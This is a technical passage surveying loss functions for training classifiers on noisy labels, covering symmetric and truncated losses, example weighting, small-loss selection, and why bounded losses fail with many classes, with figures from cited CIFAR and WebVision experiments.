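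Cross-entropy does not satisfy the condition, because its best prediction gives each class a probability equal to that class's weight w. Lq with q below 1 does not satisfy it either, because its best prediction gives each class a probability proportional to w^(1/(1−q)). At q = 0.7, with ten classes and 40% uniform noise, Lq's best prediction gives the true class a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.6 under cross-entropy. At 80% noise, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.2.

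Truncating Lq at 0.5 is enough to ensure that the average loss over an input's noisy labels is lowest when the model gives probability 1 to the most common label. The truncated loss is constant for probabilities of 0.5 or less, and two classes cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so at most one label has a loss below that constant. The average is lowest when that label is the most common one and its probability is 1. This holds for every q, and for cross-entropy truncated at the same point. The guarantee is stronger than the one from the gap argument, but it assumes that training finds the minimum, and the truncated loss is flat wherever no class has more than half the probability.

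Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, give a test that is easier to apply. The variation ratio of a loss is its steepest slope divided by its shallowest as p runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 for mean absolute error, about 2.72 for the exponential loss e^(−p), and infinite for cross-entropy. A loss is asymmetric if its variation ratio is no larger than the weight of the most common label divided by the weight of any other label. Moving a little probability from a less common label to the most common one lowers the loss for the most common label and raises the loss for the other. The weighted sum of the losses cannot rise if the ratio of the two weights is at least as large as the ratio of the slopes.

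One of their losses, −ln(p + a), is cross-entropy with a constant a added to p. Its ratio is (1 + a)/a, so the noise determines how large a must be.

| Noise | Largest ratio allowed | Smallest a |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ten classes, 40% | 13.5 | 0.08 |
| Uniform, ten classes, 80% | 2.25 | 0.8 |
| Class-dependent, 40% to a single wrong class | 1.5 | 2 |

By this measure, 40% noise that always produces the same wrong label is harder to tolerate than 80% uniform noise. To tolerate it, the loss has to be almost linear, like mean absolute error, so it loses much of what makes cross-entropy easy to train with. Passing the ratio test is sufficient for noise tolerance but not necessary. A loss truncated at 0.5 is noise tolerant, even though its slope is zero below the threshold, which makes its ratio infinite.

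Two constructions from 2026 start from an ordinary loss and make it symmetric. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, subtract the average of the loss over all labels:

L_sym(y) = L(y) − (L(1) + … + L(K))/K.

The results add up to zero over the labels for every prediction, so the new loss is symmetric with C = 0. They proved that any loss can be split into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. Applied to cross-entropy, the formula gives the average score minus the labelled class's score. For the scores 1, −2 and 3, whose average is 0.67, the losses for the three classes are −0.33, 2.67 and −2.33.

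This is the unhinged loss for many classes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved that, apart from scaling and added constants, it is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never rises as the labelled class's score rises. If a loss is convex and its values for all labels add up to a constant, each value equals that constant minus a sum of convex functions, so it is also concave and must be linear. Like the two-class version, the loss has no lower limit, so they rescale the vector of scores to a fixed length before computing it.

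Cross-entropy and the unhinged loss have the same gradients when all the scores are equal. An untrained network's scores are nearly equal, so cross-entropy at first behaves like a symmetric loss, which is consistent with the early-learning phase described above.

Hu and Ma build losses from a function of a single probability in two ways. Target separation subtracts a fraction τ of the average loss over the other labels from the loss for the recorded label. At τ = 1 the result is symmetric and equals Lemire Paquin and colleagues' formula multiplied by K/(K − 1). Smaller values of τ can still give an asymmetric loss, with a looser limit on the slopes. For ten classes, 80% uniform noise and τ = 0.3, the allowed ratio between the steepest and shallowest slopes rises from 2.25 to about 2.96. (The paper gives 234/70, or 3.34, but its inequality works out to 234/79.) Binary reduction pairs the labelled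 class with each other class, applies a two-class loss to only those two probabilities, and averages over the pairs. If the two-class loss is symmetric, so is the average.

### What changes with real networks

All these results describe the exact minimiser on unlimited data. In that setting, as Priebe and colleagues' proof implies, cross-entropy also gives the right answers under uniform noise. Let g be the probability of a class for some input when the labels are clean. Olmin and Lindsten show that the probability under noisy labels is

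(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · g + η/(K − 1).

The factor is the one in the symmetry theorem and is the same for every class, so a classifier that reproduces these probabilities predicts the same classes as one trained on clean labels. This holds even if η varies between inputs, as long as the wrong labels are evenly spread and η stays below (K − 1)/K.

Long and Servedio's result does not contradict this, because a weighted vote over a fixed set of rules may be unable to match the noisy probabilities. The loss then determines how the model compromises between examples, and a convex loss such as the exponential gives heavy weight to examples the model gets confidently wrong. The symmetry theorem also holds for such restricted models, so it is more useful for a linear classifier than for a deep network. For a network flexible enough to match the probabilities everywhere, the theorem gives mean absolute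 error no accuracy advantage over cross-entropy under uniform noise.

Symmetric losses do not give trustworthy probabilities. Training with cross-entropy on noisy labels makes a classifier underconfident, but the best prediction under mean absolute error puts all the probability on one class, even for an ambiguous image. Ghosh and colleagues write that the minimiser of mean absolute error reproduces the true class probabilities, but this is false when each example has a single label. Olmin and Lindsten proved that no symmetric loss guarantees calibration. In a calibrated classifier, for example, about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence are right.

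Zhang and Sabuncu point out that when data are limited and a network can memorise its whole training set, loss correction with the exact transition matrix has the same minimum as plain cross-entropy, provided the correct label is the most common one for each class. At that minimum, the network gives every recorded label a probability of 1. The same is true of mean absolute error, Lq and truncated losses, since each is lowest for an example when its recorded label has probability 1. A large network that reached the exact minimum of any of these losses would therefore fit every wrong label. If a robust loss helps such a network, it does so by changing the path that training takes, or by making the wrong labels so slow to fit that training ends first.

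Ghosh and colleagues do have a theorem for limited data, which applies to sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. The extra error from limited data is at most the usual clean-data bound divided by the factor in the symmetry theorem. For ten classes, this makes the bound 1.8 times as large at 40% noise and nine times as large at 80%. But the usual bound is useful only if the examples far outnumber the VC dimension, and networks that can fit random labels on an entire training set are far from meeting that condition.

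According to *Label Noise* (2023), no model's expected cross-entropy on noisy labels can be lower than the average entropy of those labels. With ten classes, 40% uniform noise and no ambiguous inputs, this lower bound is 1.55. If the training loss falls well below it, the network is memorising labels. The paper proposes keeping the training loss above the bound, which requires only a rough estimate of the noise rate.

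In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, mean absolute error lost accuracy under uniform noise, although in theory it should lose none. On MNIST its accuracy fell only from 99.2% without noise to 98.0% with 60% noise, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 78.1% to 53.3%. Squared error, which is not symmetric, reached 52.6% on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, and cross-entropy reached 30.8%. So on those images, something other than exact symmetry produced most of the gain over cross-entropy. But on two small news collections with 60% noise, squared error did no better than cross-entropy, while mean absolute error did clearly better.

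### Where the errors fall

The theorems also depend on the correct label being the most common one for each kind of input. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, call the noise rate at which this stops being true the tipping point. If each class's errors are spread evenly over s wrong classes, the tipping point is s/(s + 1), regardless of the total number of classes. With ten classes and uniform noise, s is 9 and the tipping point is 90%. It is 83% when s is 5, 67% when s is 2, and 50% when all the errors in a class get the same wrong label.

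If errors depend on the input, there may be no safe overall error rate. According to Oyen and colleagues' analysis, the most damaging errors replace the correct label with the second most likely class on examples where the correct class is clearest, because this creates a boundary between classes where there should be none. They tested this on artificial two-dimensional points, with ten classes, 100 training examples per class and a small network. Under uniform noise, the network stayed accurate almost until the tipping point. With the most damaging errors, accuracy fell significantly at noise rates of 10% and 20%. In five dimensions, the difference between input-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

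People probably do not make the most damaging kind of error very often, since they tend to mislabel unclear examples. But unclear examples can form a group of their own, such as the blurred foxes described earlier, and an exact minimiser of any noise-tolerant loss would label those foxes as dogs. Toner (2025) concludes in *Robust loss functions for machine learning in the presence of noisy labels* that noise-tolerant losses are rare and do not exist for most models of noise.

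Oyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 were less dramatic. They compared class-dependent noise with noise that depended on how closely each image resembled other classes, as measured by a simple code for visual similarity. This image-dependent noise was not the most damaging kind they studied. When errors could go to five classes, a network with no protection reached 80.8% accuracy with 20% class-dependent noise and 78.7% with 20% image-dependent noise. At 40% noise, the figures were 66.9% and 63.7%. When all errors went to a single class, accuracy at 40% noise was about a point higher with image-dependent noise. In that setting, symmetric cross-entropy, a robust loss that adds a multiple of mean absolute error to cross-entropy, did much better under image-dependent noise, with 74.7% against 57.4%. The team did not repeat these runs to measure chance variation, so the small differences mean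 little.

When class-dependent errors all went to a single wrong class, raising the noise rate from 40% to 60% cut the unprotected network's accuracy from 58.9% to 35.3%. The accuracy of CleanLab, a method that removes examples whose labels look wrong, fell from 83.4% to 21.7%. At 60%, every protective method that Oyen and colleagues tested, including symmetric cross-entropy, was less accurate than the unprotected network. By then the wrong label was the most common one for each class, so a method that discounts minority labels would discount the correct ones.

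## How truncated and other robust losses work

Even a robust loss reaches its minimum when a large network fits every wrong label, so it can help such a network only by changing the course of training, which the loss's gradients determine.

### The pull of a single example

Let s be the score of the labelled class and p its probability after softmax. An example's pull is the rate at which its loss falls as s rises, so a larger pull raises s more in the next training step. It equals the rate at which the loss falls as p rises, multiplied by the rate at which p rises with s. With softmax, the second rate is always p(1 − p), so only the first depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, −ln p, falls at the rate 1/p, so its pull is (1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p. The table gives the pull for the other losses, with q = 0.7 and k = 0.5, and with mean absolute error written as 1 − p.

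| Loss | Fall in loss as p rises | Pull | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1/p | 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.0099 |
| Lq | p^(q−1) | p^q(1 − p) | 0.093 | 0.28 | 0.039 |
| Truncated Lq | p^(q−1) above k, otherwise 0 | p^q(1 − p) above k, otherwise 0 | 0.093 | 0.28 | 0 |

When p = 0.01, the network almost rules out the example's label. Under cross-entropy, such an example pulls as hard as ten examples that the network has already learned to p = 0.9. Under mean absolute error, it pulls a ninth as hard as one of those examples, and under Lq, a bit less than half as hard. Under the truncated loss, it has no pull.

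The same gradient step also lowers the scores of the other classes, by a total equal to the pull and in proportion to their probabilities. For any loss that depends only on p, the pull therefore determines the gradient's size, and the choice of loss doesn't affect its direction. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, use this to treat each loss as a rule for weighting examples. Zhang and Sabuncu had written that mean absolute error treats every example equally, but this is true only of the first factor, the loss's derivative with respect to p. With the softmax factor included, the pull of mean absolute error is greatest at p = 0.5, and that of Lq at p = q/(1 + q), or 0.41 for q = 0.7.

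When p is below the value where a robust loss has its strongest pull, the loss magnifies small differences between examples. Correctly labelled examples reinforce one another, so their p rises early in training, which strengthens their pull and makes p rise faster still. As the network learns the true pattern, p falls for many mislabelled examples, and their pull weakens. Cross-entropy reduces these differences, because its pull grows as p falls. Ou and Zhang tracked both groups on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise. The network moved steadily away from the wrong labels under the more robust losses and steadily towards them under cross-entropy.

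They also measured the ratio of the average weight of correctly labelled examples to that of mislabelled ones while training on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors. Cross-entropy had a ratio of 0.53 and lost 28.5 points of accuracy to the noise, an Lq loss had a ratio of 0.72 and lost 21.9 points, and mean absolute error had a ratio of 1.32 and lost 10.4 points. The ratio does not fully explain the drop in accuracy, because one asymmetric loss had a ratio of 1.28 and still lost 21.7 points.

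The protection can also wear off late in training. An example's pull fades as p nears 1 under every loss in the table, so the mislabelled examples may come to dominate, as they do under cross-entropy. When Ou and Zhang trained on MNIST for a long time with a constant step size, mean absolute error ended up fitting the wrong labels too. Changing only the step size made cross-entropy look robust, so some of the difference between two losses may come from the training schedule. Truncation keeps examples below the threshold from gradually influencing the model, because their pull is exactly zero.

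### The truncated Lq loss

For q = 0.7 and k = 0.5, the truncated loss equals Lq when p is above 0.5 and stays at (1 − 0.5^0.7)/0.7 = 0.549 when p is 0.5 or less. Zhang and Sabuncu rewrote the training problem so that this cut-off becomes a choice of which examples to use. Each example i gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and training minimises the sum over all examples of

w · (Lq − 0.549).

For fixed network parameters, the best w is 1 if the example's Lq loss is below 0.549 and 0 if it is above. An example with p = 0.6 has a loss of 0.429, so keeping it adds 0.429 − 0.549 = −0.120 to the sum. An example with p = 0.01 has a loss of 1.372, so keeping it would add 1.372 − 0.549 = 0.823, while dropping it adds nothing. With the best weights, the sum differs from the total truncated loss only by a constant, so the same network parameters minimize both.

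The advantage of this form is that a program can alternate between the weights and the network:

1. Train on all the examples with the ordinary Lq loss for a warm-up period.
2. Compute p for every training example, and set w to 1 where p is above k and to 0 elsewhere.
3. Train on the kept examples with Lq for ten epochs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.

Zhang and Sabuncu call step 2 pruning, but a dropped example can return at the next pruning if the network, after training on the others, gives its label a high enough probability. They pruned with the saved network that had the best validation accuracy, rather than the latest one, to avoid selecting training data with a network that had begun to memorise labels. Their validation labels were also noisy. For a deep network, the method finds at best a local minimum.

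The warm-up lasted 40 of 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 of 150 on CIFAR-100, ending in both cases when the step size first dropped. Without a warm-up, the network would hardly start learning. A new network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, far below the threshold of 0.5, so nearly every example has a pull of zero. If the starting scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is close to what standard set-ups produce, only about one example in a hundred starts above 0.5. The random starting parameters determine which examples these are, whether or not their labels are correct. Under plain Lq, an example with p = 0.1 has a pull of 0.18, which is enough to learn from.

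The warm-up also has to end at a suitable time. If it ends too early, the network still gives low probabilities to many correct labels, and if it ends too late, the network has memorised some wrong labels that pruning then fails to remove. With q = 0.7, Zhang and Sabuncu saw no overfitting on CIFAR-10 at noise rates up to 50%, so the stopping time matters less for an Lq warm-up than for a cross-entropy one. A higher q delayed overfitting further, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy on clean data.

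A higher threshold k excludes more wrong labels but also more correct ones, so the best value depends on the noise. Zhang and Sabuncu used k = 0.5 throughout.

### Other cut-offs and caps

Several losses related to the truncated loss also depend only on p. The table gives their formulas and their pulls at the same three probabilities.

| Loss | Formula | Pull | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
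| Piecewise-zero, c = 0.1 | −ln p above c, otherwise 0 | 1 − p above c, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Blurry, γ = 0.5 | −p^γ · ln p | p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ ln p) | 0.090 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Partially Huberised cross-entropy, τ = 2 | −ln p above 1/τ, otherwise −τp + ln τ + 1 | 1 − p above 1/τ, otherwise τp(1 − p) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.020 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, a = 0.5 | −(1 − a) ln p + a(1 − p) | (1 − a + ap)(1 − p) | 0.095 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

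Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, studied the Piecewise-zero and Blurry losses. Piecewise-zero has the same gradients as cross-entropy truncated at c. Its value drops to zero at the cut-off instead of staying constant, but the drop does not affect gradient descent. At c = 0.1, a ten-class network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 would reach the lowest possible loss. Training still works because gradient descent follows the slope instead of searching for that minimum. Pellegrino and colleagues trained with ordinary cross-entropy for one epoch before switching to Piecewise-zero, for the same reason that Zhang and Sabuncu used a warm-up.

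Blurry loss pushes the network away from unlikely labels instead of ignoring them. This happens when p, the probability the network gives the label, is below e^(−1/γ), which is 0.135 for γ = 0.5. A new ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the first steps would push it away from correct labels too. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, Pellegrino and colleagues saw reversed gradients for most correctly labelled images in the first epochs, but these soon turned the right way. Their network had already trained on ImageNet, which probably helped.

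They measured how well a model trained with each loss could pick out the wrong labels, not its test accuracy. Their metric was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that get flagged. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, both losses scored 0.912, against 0.909 for Lq and 0.769 for cross-entropy. They tuned γ and c for each setting but kept q at 0.7 for Lq, so the result shows a clear gain over cross-entropy but no real gain over Lq. The best cut-offs were between 0.005 and 0.10, far below Zhang and Sabuncu's 0.5, and mostly rose with the noise rate. However, the main experiments lasted only ten epochs, so many correct labels would still have had modest probabilities.

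Partially Huberised cross-entropy reduces the influence of unlikely labels without removing it. Menon, Rawat and colleagues introduced it in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (2020), which starts from gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. They proved that clipping does not in general protect against wrong labels, even though it stops any single example from causing a large change. For a linear classifier with two classes, clipping amounts to replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line in the score. A mislabelled example far on the wrong side of the boundary then keeps a constant influence, however far away it is. The loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's result still applies, and noise can reduce the classifier to guessing.

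Their alternative limits only the factor 1/p, replacing it with τ when p is below 1/τ, and leaves the softmax factor unchanged. The loss is cross-entropy above this threshold and τ times mean absolute error below it, and the two pieces meet without a jump. At τ = 2, an example with p = 0.01 has a pull of 0.020, so it can still have a small influence on the network. Lq also weakens such examples, but its factor p^(q−1), unlike this one, has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

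Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* that a fixed τ suits only part of training. If correct labels have p = 0.2 early on and wrong ones have p = 0.08, the factor 1/p is 5 for the correct labels and 12.5 for the wrong ones. A limit of τ = 2 would cut both to 2, and the whole dataset would train on mean absolute error, which is slow. A limit of 7.5 would keep the wrong labels' factor at 1.5 times that of the correct labels. Later, with p = 0.9 for correct labels and 0.01 for wrong ones, the factors are 1.1 and 100, and the same ratio needs a limit of about 1.7. Their method therefore resets τ at every step to hold the ratio at a chosen value. Since nobody knows which labels are wrong, it fits two bell curves to the examples' cross-entropy values and treats the curve with the lower average as the correct labels.

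In a comparison on CIFAR-10, the adjustable limit did barely better than a fixed one under 50% uniform noise, but much better under instance-dependent noise. Like a fixed limit, it assumes that mislabelled examples have higher losses. It also assumes that the losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples each follow a bell curve.

### Mixing losses

Symmetric cross-entropy keeps a large pull on unlikely labels, because the pull from its cross-entropy part does not fade. With equal weights on cross-entropy and mean absolute error, an example with p = 0.01 has a pull of 0.50, half its pull under cross-entropy and 13 times its pull under Lq. Matching the Lq pull there would mean reducing the weight on cross-entropy to about 3%. The mixture therefore learns quickly but is more exposed to wrong labels, so the weight a has to be set to suit the noise.

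Normalised losses start from a different idea, which Xingjun Ma and colleagues proposed in 2020. Dividing any loss by the sum of its values over all possible labels gives a symmetric loss, because the results always add up to 1. For cross-entropy the formula is

ln p / (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K),

where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of all K classes. For the three-class prediction used earlier, (0.118, 0.006, 0.876), the cross-entropy losses are 2.13, 5.13 and 0.13, and the normalised losses are 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02.

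The pull now depends on every class's probability, and the denominator makes it shrink quickly. When ten classes each have probability 0.1, the pull on the labelled class is 0.039, against 0.9 for plain cross-entropy. When the labelled class reaches 0.9 and the rest share the remainder equally, the pull is 0.003, against 0.1. Ou and Zhang likewise found that the average weight during training with normalised cross-entropy was largest at the start and then fell much faster than with cross-entropy, and the network stopped learning too early. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, it fitted only 32% of the training images.

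Ma and colleagues therefore paired such a loss with one of another kind. An "active" loss, such as normalised cross-entropy, only raises the labelled class's probability. A "passive" loss, such as mean absolute error, also explicitly lowers the others. Their active-passive loss is

α · (normalised cross-entropy) + β · (mean absolute error),

with weights α and β that users choose for each dataset. Both parts are symmetric, so the sum is too. Ou and Zhang object that the distinction depends on how one writes the formula. Mean absolute error is passive as a sum of differences over all classes and active as 2 − 2p, and these are the same number. They explain the benefit by timing. The pull of normalised cross-entropy is strongest at the start, and the pull of mean absolute error grows later, so each covers the period in which the other is weak. On clean CIFAR-100, the pair reached 68.3% test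 accuracy, against 29.7% for normalised cross-entropy alone and 9.9% for mean absolute error alone. Cross-entropy reached 71.0%.

### Selecting examples by rank

Small-loss selection keeps cross-entropy and drops the examples with the highest losses. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, describe the usual procedure. For every batch, the program computes each example's loss, keeps a set share with the lowest losses, and updates the network on those alone. A common rule for the share to keep in epoch T is

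1 − min(η · T/T₀, η),

where η is the noise rate and T₀ is the epoch at which the rule reaches its final value. With η = 0.4 and T₀ = 10, the program keeps every example in epoch 0, 80% in epoch 5, and 60% from epoch 10 onwards. The gradual start does the job of the warm-up in the truncated loss.

Co-teaching trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on them. If a single network selected its own examples, training on a mislabelled one would lower that example's loss and make the network more likely to select it again. Two networks with different random starting points make partly different mistakes, so exchanging selections weakens this cycle.

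Ranking compares examples with each other, while truncation compares each one with a fixed threshold. Ranking therefore works at any stage of training and with any number of classes, and the examples it keeps contribute their full cross-entropy gradient. However, it needs an estimate of the noise rate, which is hard to get when label errors depend on the input. It also keeps the same number of examples from every batch, although the number of wrong labels varies. With 40% noise, a batch of 128 contains 51 wrong labels on average but can contain 60. Ranking would still keep 77 examples when only 68 have correct labels, so at least nine of those kept would have wrong labels.

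Xia and colleagues raise two further objections. Selected examples all count equally, even though those with losses near the cut-off are more likely to be wrong. And the program discards high-loss examples for good, although some have correct labels. Their method borrows M-estimators from statistics, which limit the influence of outliers by applying a flattening function to each example's error. One of the three they use, named after the statistician Olivier Catoni, turns a cross-entropy loss L into

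ln(1 + L + L²/2) if L ≤ σ, and ln(1 + σ + σ²/2) otherwise.

When L is above σ, the function is constant, so the example contributes no gradient. Below σ, the function multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by (1 + L)/(1 + L + L²/2), which is 0.92 at p = 0.6 and would be 0.35 at p = 0.01 without the cut-off. Another of the three functions, 1 − e^(−L/α²), equals 1 − p^(1/α²) because L = −ln p. This is the Lq loss with q = 1/α², apart from a constant multiplier, and truncating it at σ gives the truncated Lq loss with k = e^(−σ).

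The method is new in how it sets the loss threshold σ and when it ignores it. Each epoch, the program sets σ to the mean plus three standard deviations of the lower half of all training losses. If early losses in that half average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, σ is 2.6, and the program keeps examples with p above 0.074. If they later average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, σ is 0.4, and the program keeps only examples with p above 0.67. The cutoff on p therefore rises during training without a noise rate or a separate warm-up. The method assumes that most examples in the lower half have correct labels, which becomes doubtful when errors are very common. Every R-th epoch, the program uses the function without truncation, so that high-loss examples can influence the network again, though less strongly. Users choose R with a validation set.

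### Hard examples and wrong labels

A network can assign the same low probability p to a correct label on a hard photograph as to a wrong label. Any loss that depends only on p treats the two photographs the same way. Truncation drops both, Lq reduces the influence of both, and Blurry loss trains the network away from both labels, which does the most harm when the label is correct.

Dropping correctly labelled examples matters more at low noise rates. Suppose that 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones fall below the threshold. At a noise rate of 40%, about one dropped example in seven has a correct label. At 5%, about two in three do, and they are the difficult cases from which the network still has most to learn. Pellegrino and colleagues' detection scores show the same trend. On CIFAR-100, the best F1 score for Piecewise-zero loss was 0.80 at a noise rate of 40% and 0.51 at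 10%. The score at 10% is low partly because CIFAR-100 already contains errors that the experiment counted as correct labels. When they used test images from which other researchers had removed known errors, it rose to 0.59.

Wrong labels can also look easy. In the invented example of 200 foxes, the 100 sharp pictures get the labels fox, dog and cat 90, 8 and 2 times, and the 100 blurred ones 20, 72 and 8 times. If a network learns these frequencies during warm-up, pruning at k = 0.5 keeps the 90 correct labels among the sharp pictures and drops the 10 wrong ones. Among the blurred pictures, only "dog" has a probability above 0.5, so pruning keeps those 72 wrong labels and drops the 20 correct ones and the 8 "cat" labels. In total, pruning discards 38 photographs but lowers the share of wrong labels among the foxes only from 45% to 44%.

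Truncation thus strengthens whichever label is most common for each kind of input. Zhang and Sabuncu offer a similar explanation for why plain Lq did no better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 when they relabelled images as similar classes. The network may have become confident in the wrong labels, and Lq gives confident examples more relative weight than cross-entropy does.

Lq and partially Huberised cross-entropy keep a small gradient on examples whose labels the model gives low probability. A hard example can therefore recover if the rest of the training supports its label, but the model can also slowly memorise wrong labels. Xia and colleagues' method periodically gives such examples a second chance, as a compromise between allowing recovery and preventing memorisation.

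### Why bounded losses fail when classes are many

At the start of training, a network gives a low probability to every example's label, so a loss that discounts unlikely labels treats even correctly labelled examples as if they were mislabelled. The more classes there are, the lower this probability is and the smaller the gradient under such a loss.

| Classes | Starting p | Cross-entropy pull | Lq pull, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error pull |
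|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

At the start of training with 100 classes, a correct label has the same p as a wrong label that a ten-class network has learned to reject, so it affects training just as little. The network then underfits, failing to learn even the training data. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained with mean absolute error on clean CIFAR-100 for 2,000 epochs, test accuracy never exceeded 38.29%, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven epochs. Ou and Zhang's runs rule out a lack of capacity as the cause, because the same network fitted 99.97% of the CIFAR-100 training labels with cross-entropy but only 10.32% with mean absolute error. On CIFAR-10, training with mean absolute error fitted 98.67% of the training labels.

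Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, tested losses on the roughly one million Google images in WebVision, a dataset collected through web searches for 1,000 classes. Cross-entropy reached 62.55% accuracy. Lq with q = 0.7 reached 13.28%, and a normalised loss combined with mean absolute error reached 1.04%, although both had worked well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They ran the failing losses only once each, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

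They attribute the problem to starting scores that no longer overlap with the range where the loss has a useful gradient. A new network's scores roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however many classes there are. But the range where a bounded loss has a sizeable gradient depends on the number of classes, because a given score means a lower probability with 1,000 classes than with ten.

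Multiplying the loss by a large number does not solve this. With 1,000 classes, a factor of 1,000 would raise the starting pull of mean absolute error to about 1, but it would also raise the pull at p = 0.5 to 250, which would make training unstable.

Staats and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to choose the loss's settings so that its gradient at a typical starting score matches that of a case known to work. For Lq, q = 0.7 works with 100 classes, and matching its starting gradient with 1,000 classes requires q = 0.48. Finding this value doesn't require training a network. (The paper gives the matched gradient as 0.279, but its formula gives 0.028, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced. The value of q is right.) With q = 0.48, Lq reached 64.85% on WebVision, 2.3 points above cross-entropy.

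The second remedy is the logit bias ("logit" is another word for score). During training, the program adds a constant ε to the labelled class's score before computing the probabilities. It omits ε at test time, when there is no label. Staats and colleagues set ε so that the labelled class starts with an average probability of 0.15, which requires ε = 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000. For an example with p = 0.001 among 1,000 classes, the bias raises p to about 0.15, and the example's pull under mean absolute error rises from 0.001 to 0.13. On clean CIFAR-100, the bias raised the accuracy of mean absolute error from 6.84% to 76.49%, slightly above cross-entropy's 75.88%. On WebVision, mean absolute error with the bias reached 58.72%, which was below cross-entropy.

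The bias stays in place even when it is no longer needed. With ε = 5.2, an example whose true p is only 0.5 is treated as if p were 0.995, so its pull is 0.005 instead of 0.25, and training does little to make the network more confident. Staats and colleagues observed the resulting low confidence at test time. Lowering ε in steps from 5.2 to 2.3, and repeating the cycle three times during training, raised the WebVision result to 62.70%, level with cross-entropy.

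Ou and Zhang had reached the same diagnosis and proposed two remedies. They describe each example by its margin, ln(p/(1 − p)), which at the start of training averages about −2.6 with ten classes, −5.1 with 100 and −7.4 with 1,000. One remedy shifts the margin by a constant, which is mathematically identical to the logit bias because adding a constant to the labelled class's score shifts the margin by the same amount. The other divides the margin by its starting size and multiplies it by a chosen number before computing the weight. This widens the range in which examples have a sizeable influence but leaves the peak at p = 0.5, so half-learned examples keep their influence.

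Scaling the margin worked better than shifting it in their tests. On a 400-class part of WebVision, mean absolute error scored 0.25% accuracy, the same as guessing. Shifting the margin raised accuracy to 47.32%, and scaling it raised accuracy to 71.87%, compared with 70.16% for cross-entropy. These are single runs, but the gap between shifting and scaling was also large with 200 classes.

Both remedies also restore the influence of wrong labels on training, because a mislabeled example and one the network has not learned yet still have the same p. When Staats and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-100 images random labels, mean absolute error with the calculated bias of 3.0 scored 44.20%, below cross-entropy at 46.46%. Halving the bias to 1.5 raised the score to 55.71%, and Lq with q = 0.7 scored 61.15% without any bias. They acknowledge that their formula tends to set ε too high and suggest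 tuning it, which partly defeats the purpose of a loss without settings.

This difficulty is worse for the truncated Lq loss. Its warm-up uses plain Lq, and models trained with plain Lq at q = 0.7 learned very little on WebVision. Most correct labels would therefore still have predicted probabilities below the 0.5 threshold when pruning began. A dataset with 1,000 classes would need a lower q or a cross-entropy warm-up, and probably a lower threshold.

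## Experiments with injected noise

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so researchers usually test robust losses on errors they introduce themselves. They take a dataset whose labels they trust, set aside part of the training images for validation, and use a program to change some of the labels in both parts. They leave the test labels unchanged. They then train the same network once with cross-entropy and once with the robust loss. The gain is the difference in test accuracy, in percentage points.

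Researchers corrupt the validation labels as well as the training labels, because an engineer with noisy data would have no clean labels for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. The program that injects the noise records every change, so researchers know the noise rate and can check which wrong labels a network has memorised. These experiments don't show whether a gain carries over to the mistakes that people make.

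### Recipes for the errors

Zhang and Sabuncu write that their program for uniform noise picks a label at random, possibly the correct one. If it could pick the correct one, only 72% of the labels in their 80% setting on CIFAR-10 were wrong, which made it easier than the same setting in later papers.

Their class-dependent recipe for CIFAR-10 relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps cats and dogs, each with probability η. The other five classes keep their labels, so a nominal rate of 40% makes only 20% of all labels wrong. In CIFAR-100, the recipe moves labels from every class to the next one in the list, so the nominal rate is also the overall rate. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, they plotted the images so that similar ones lay close together, then chose neighbouring classes, such as pullovers and shirts. Such experiments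 usually stop at 40%, since at 50% the wrong label would be as common as the right one in an affected class.

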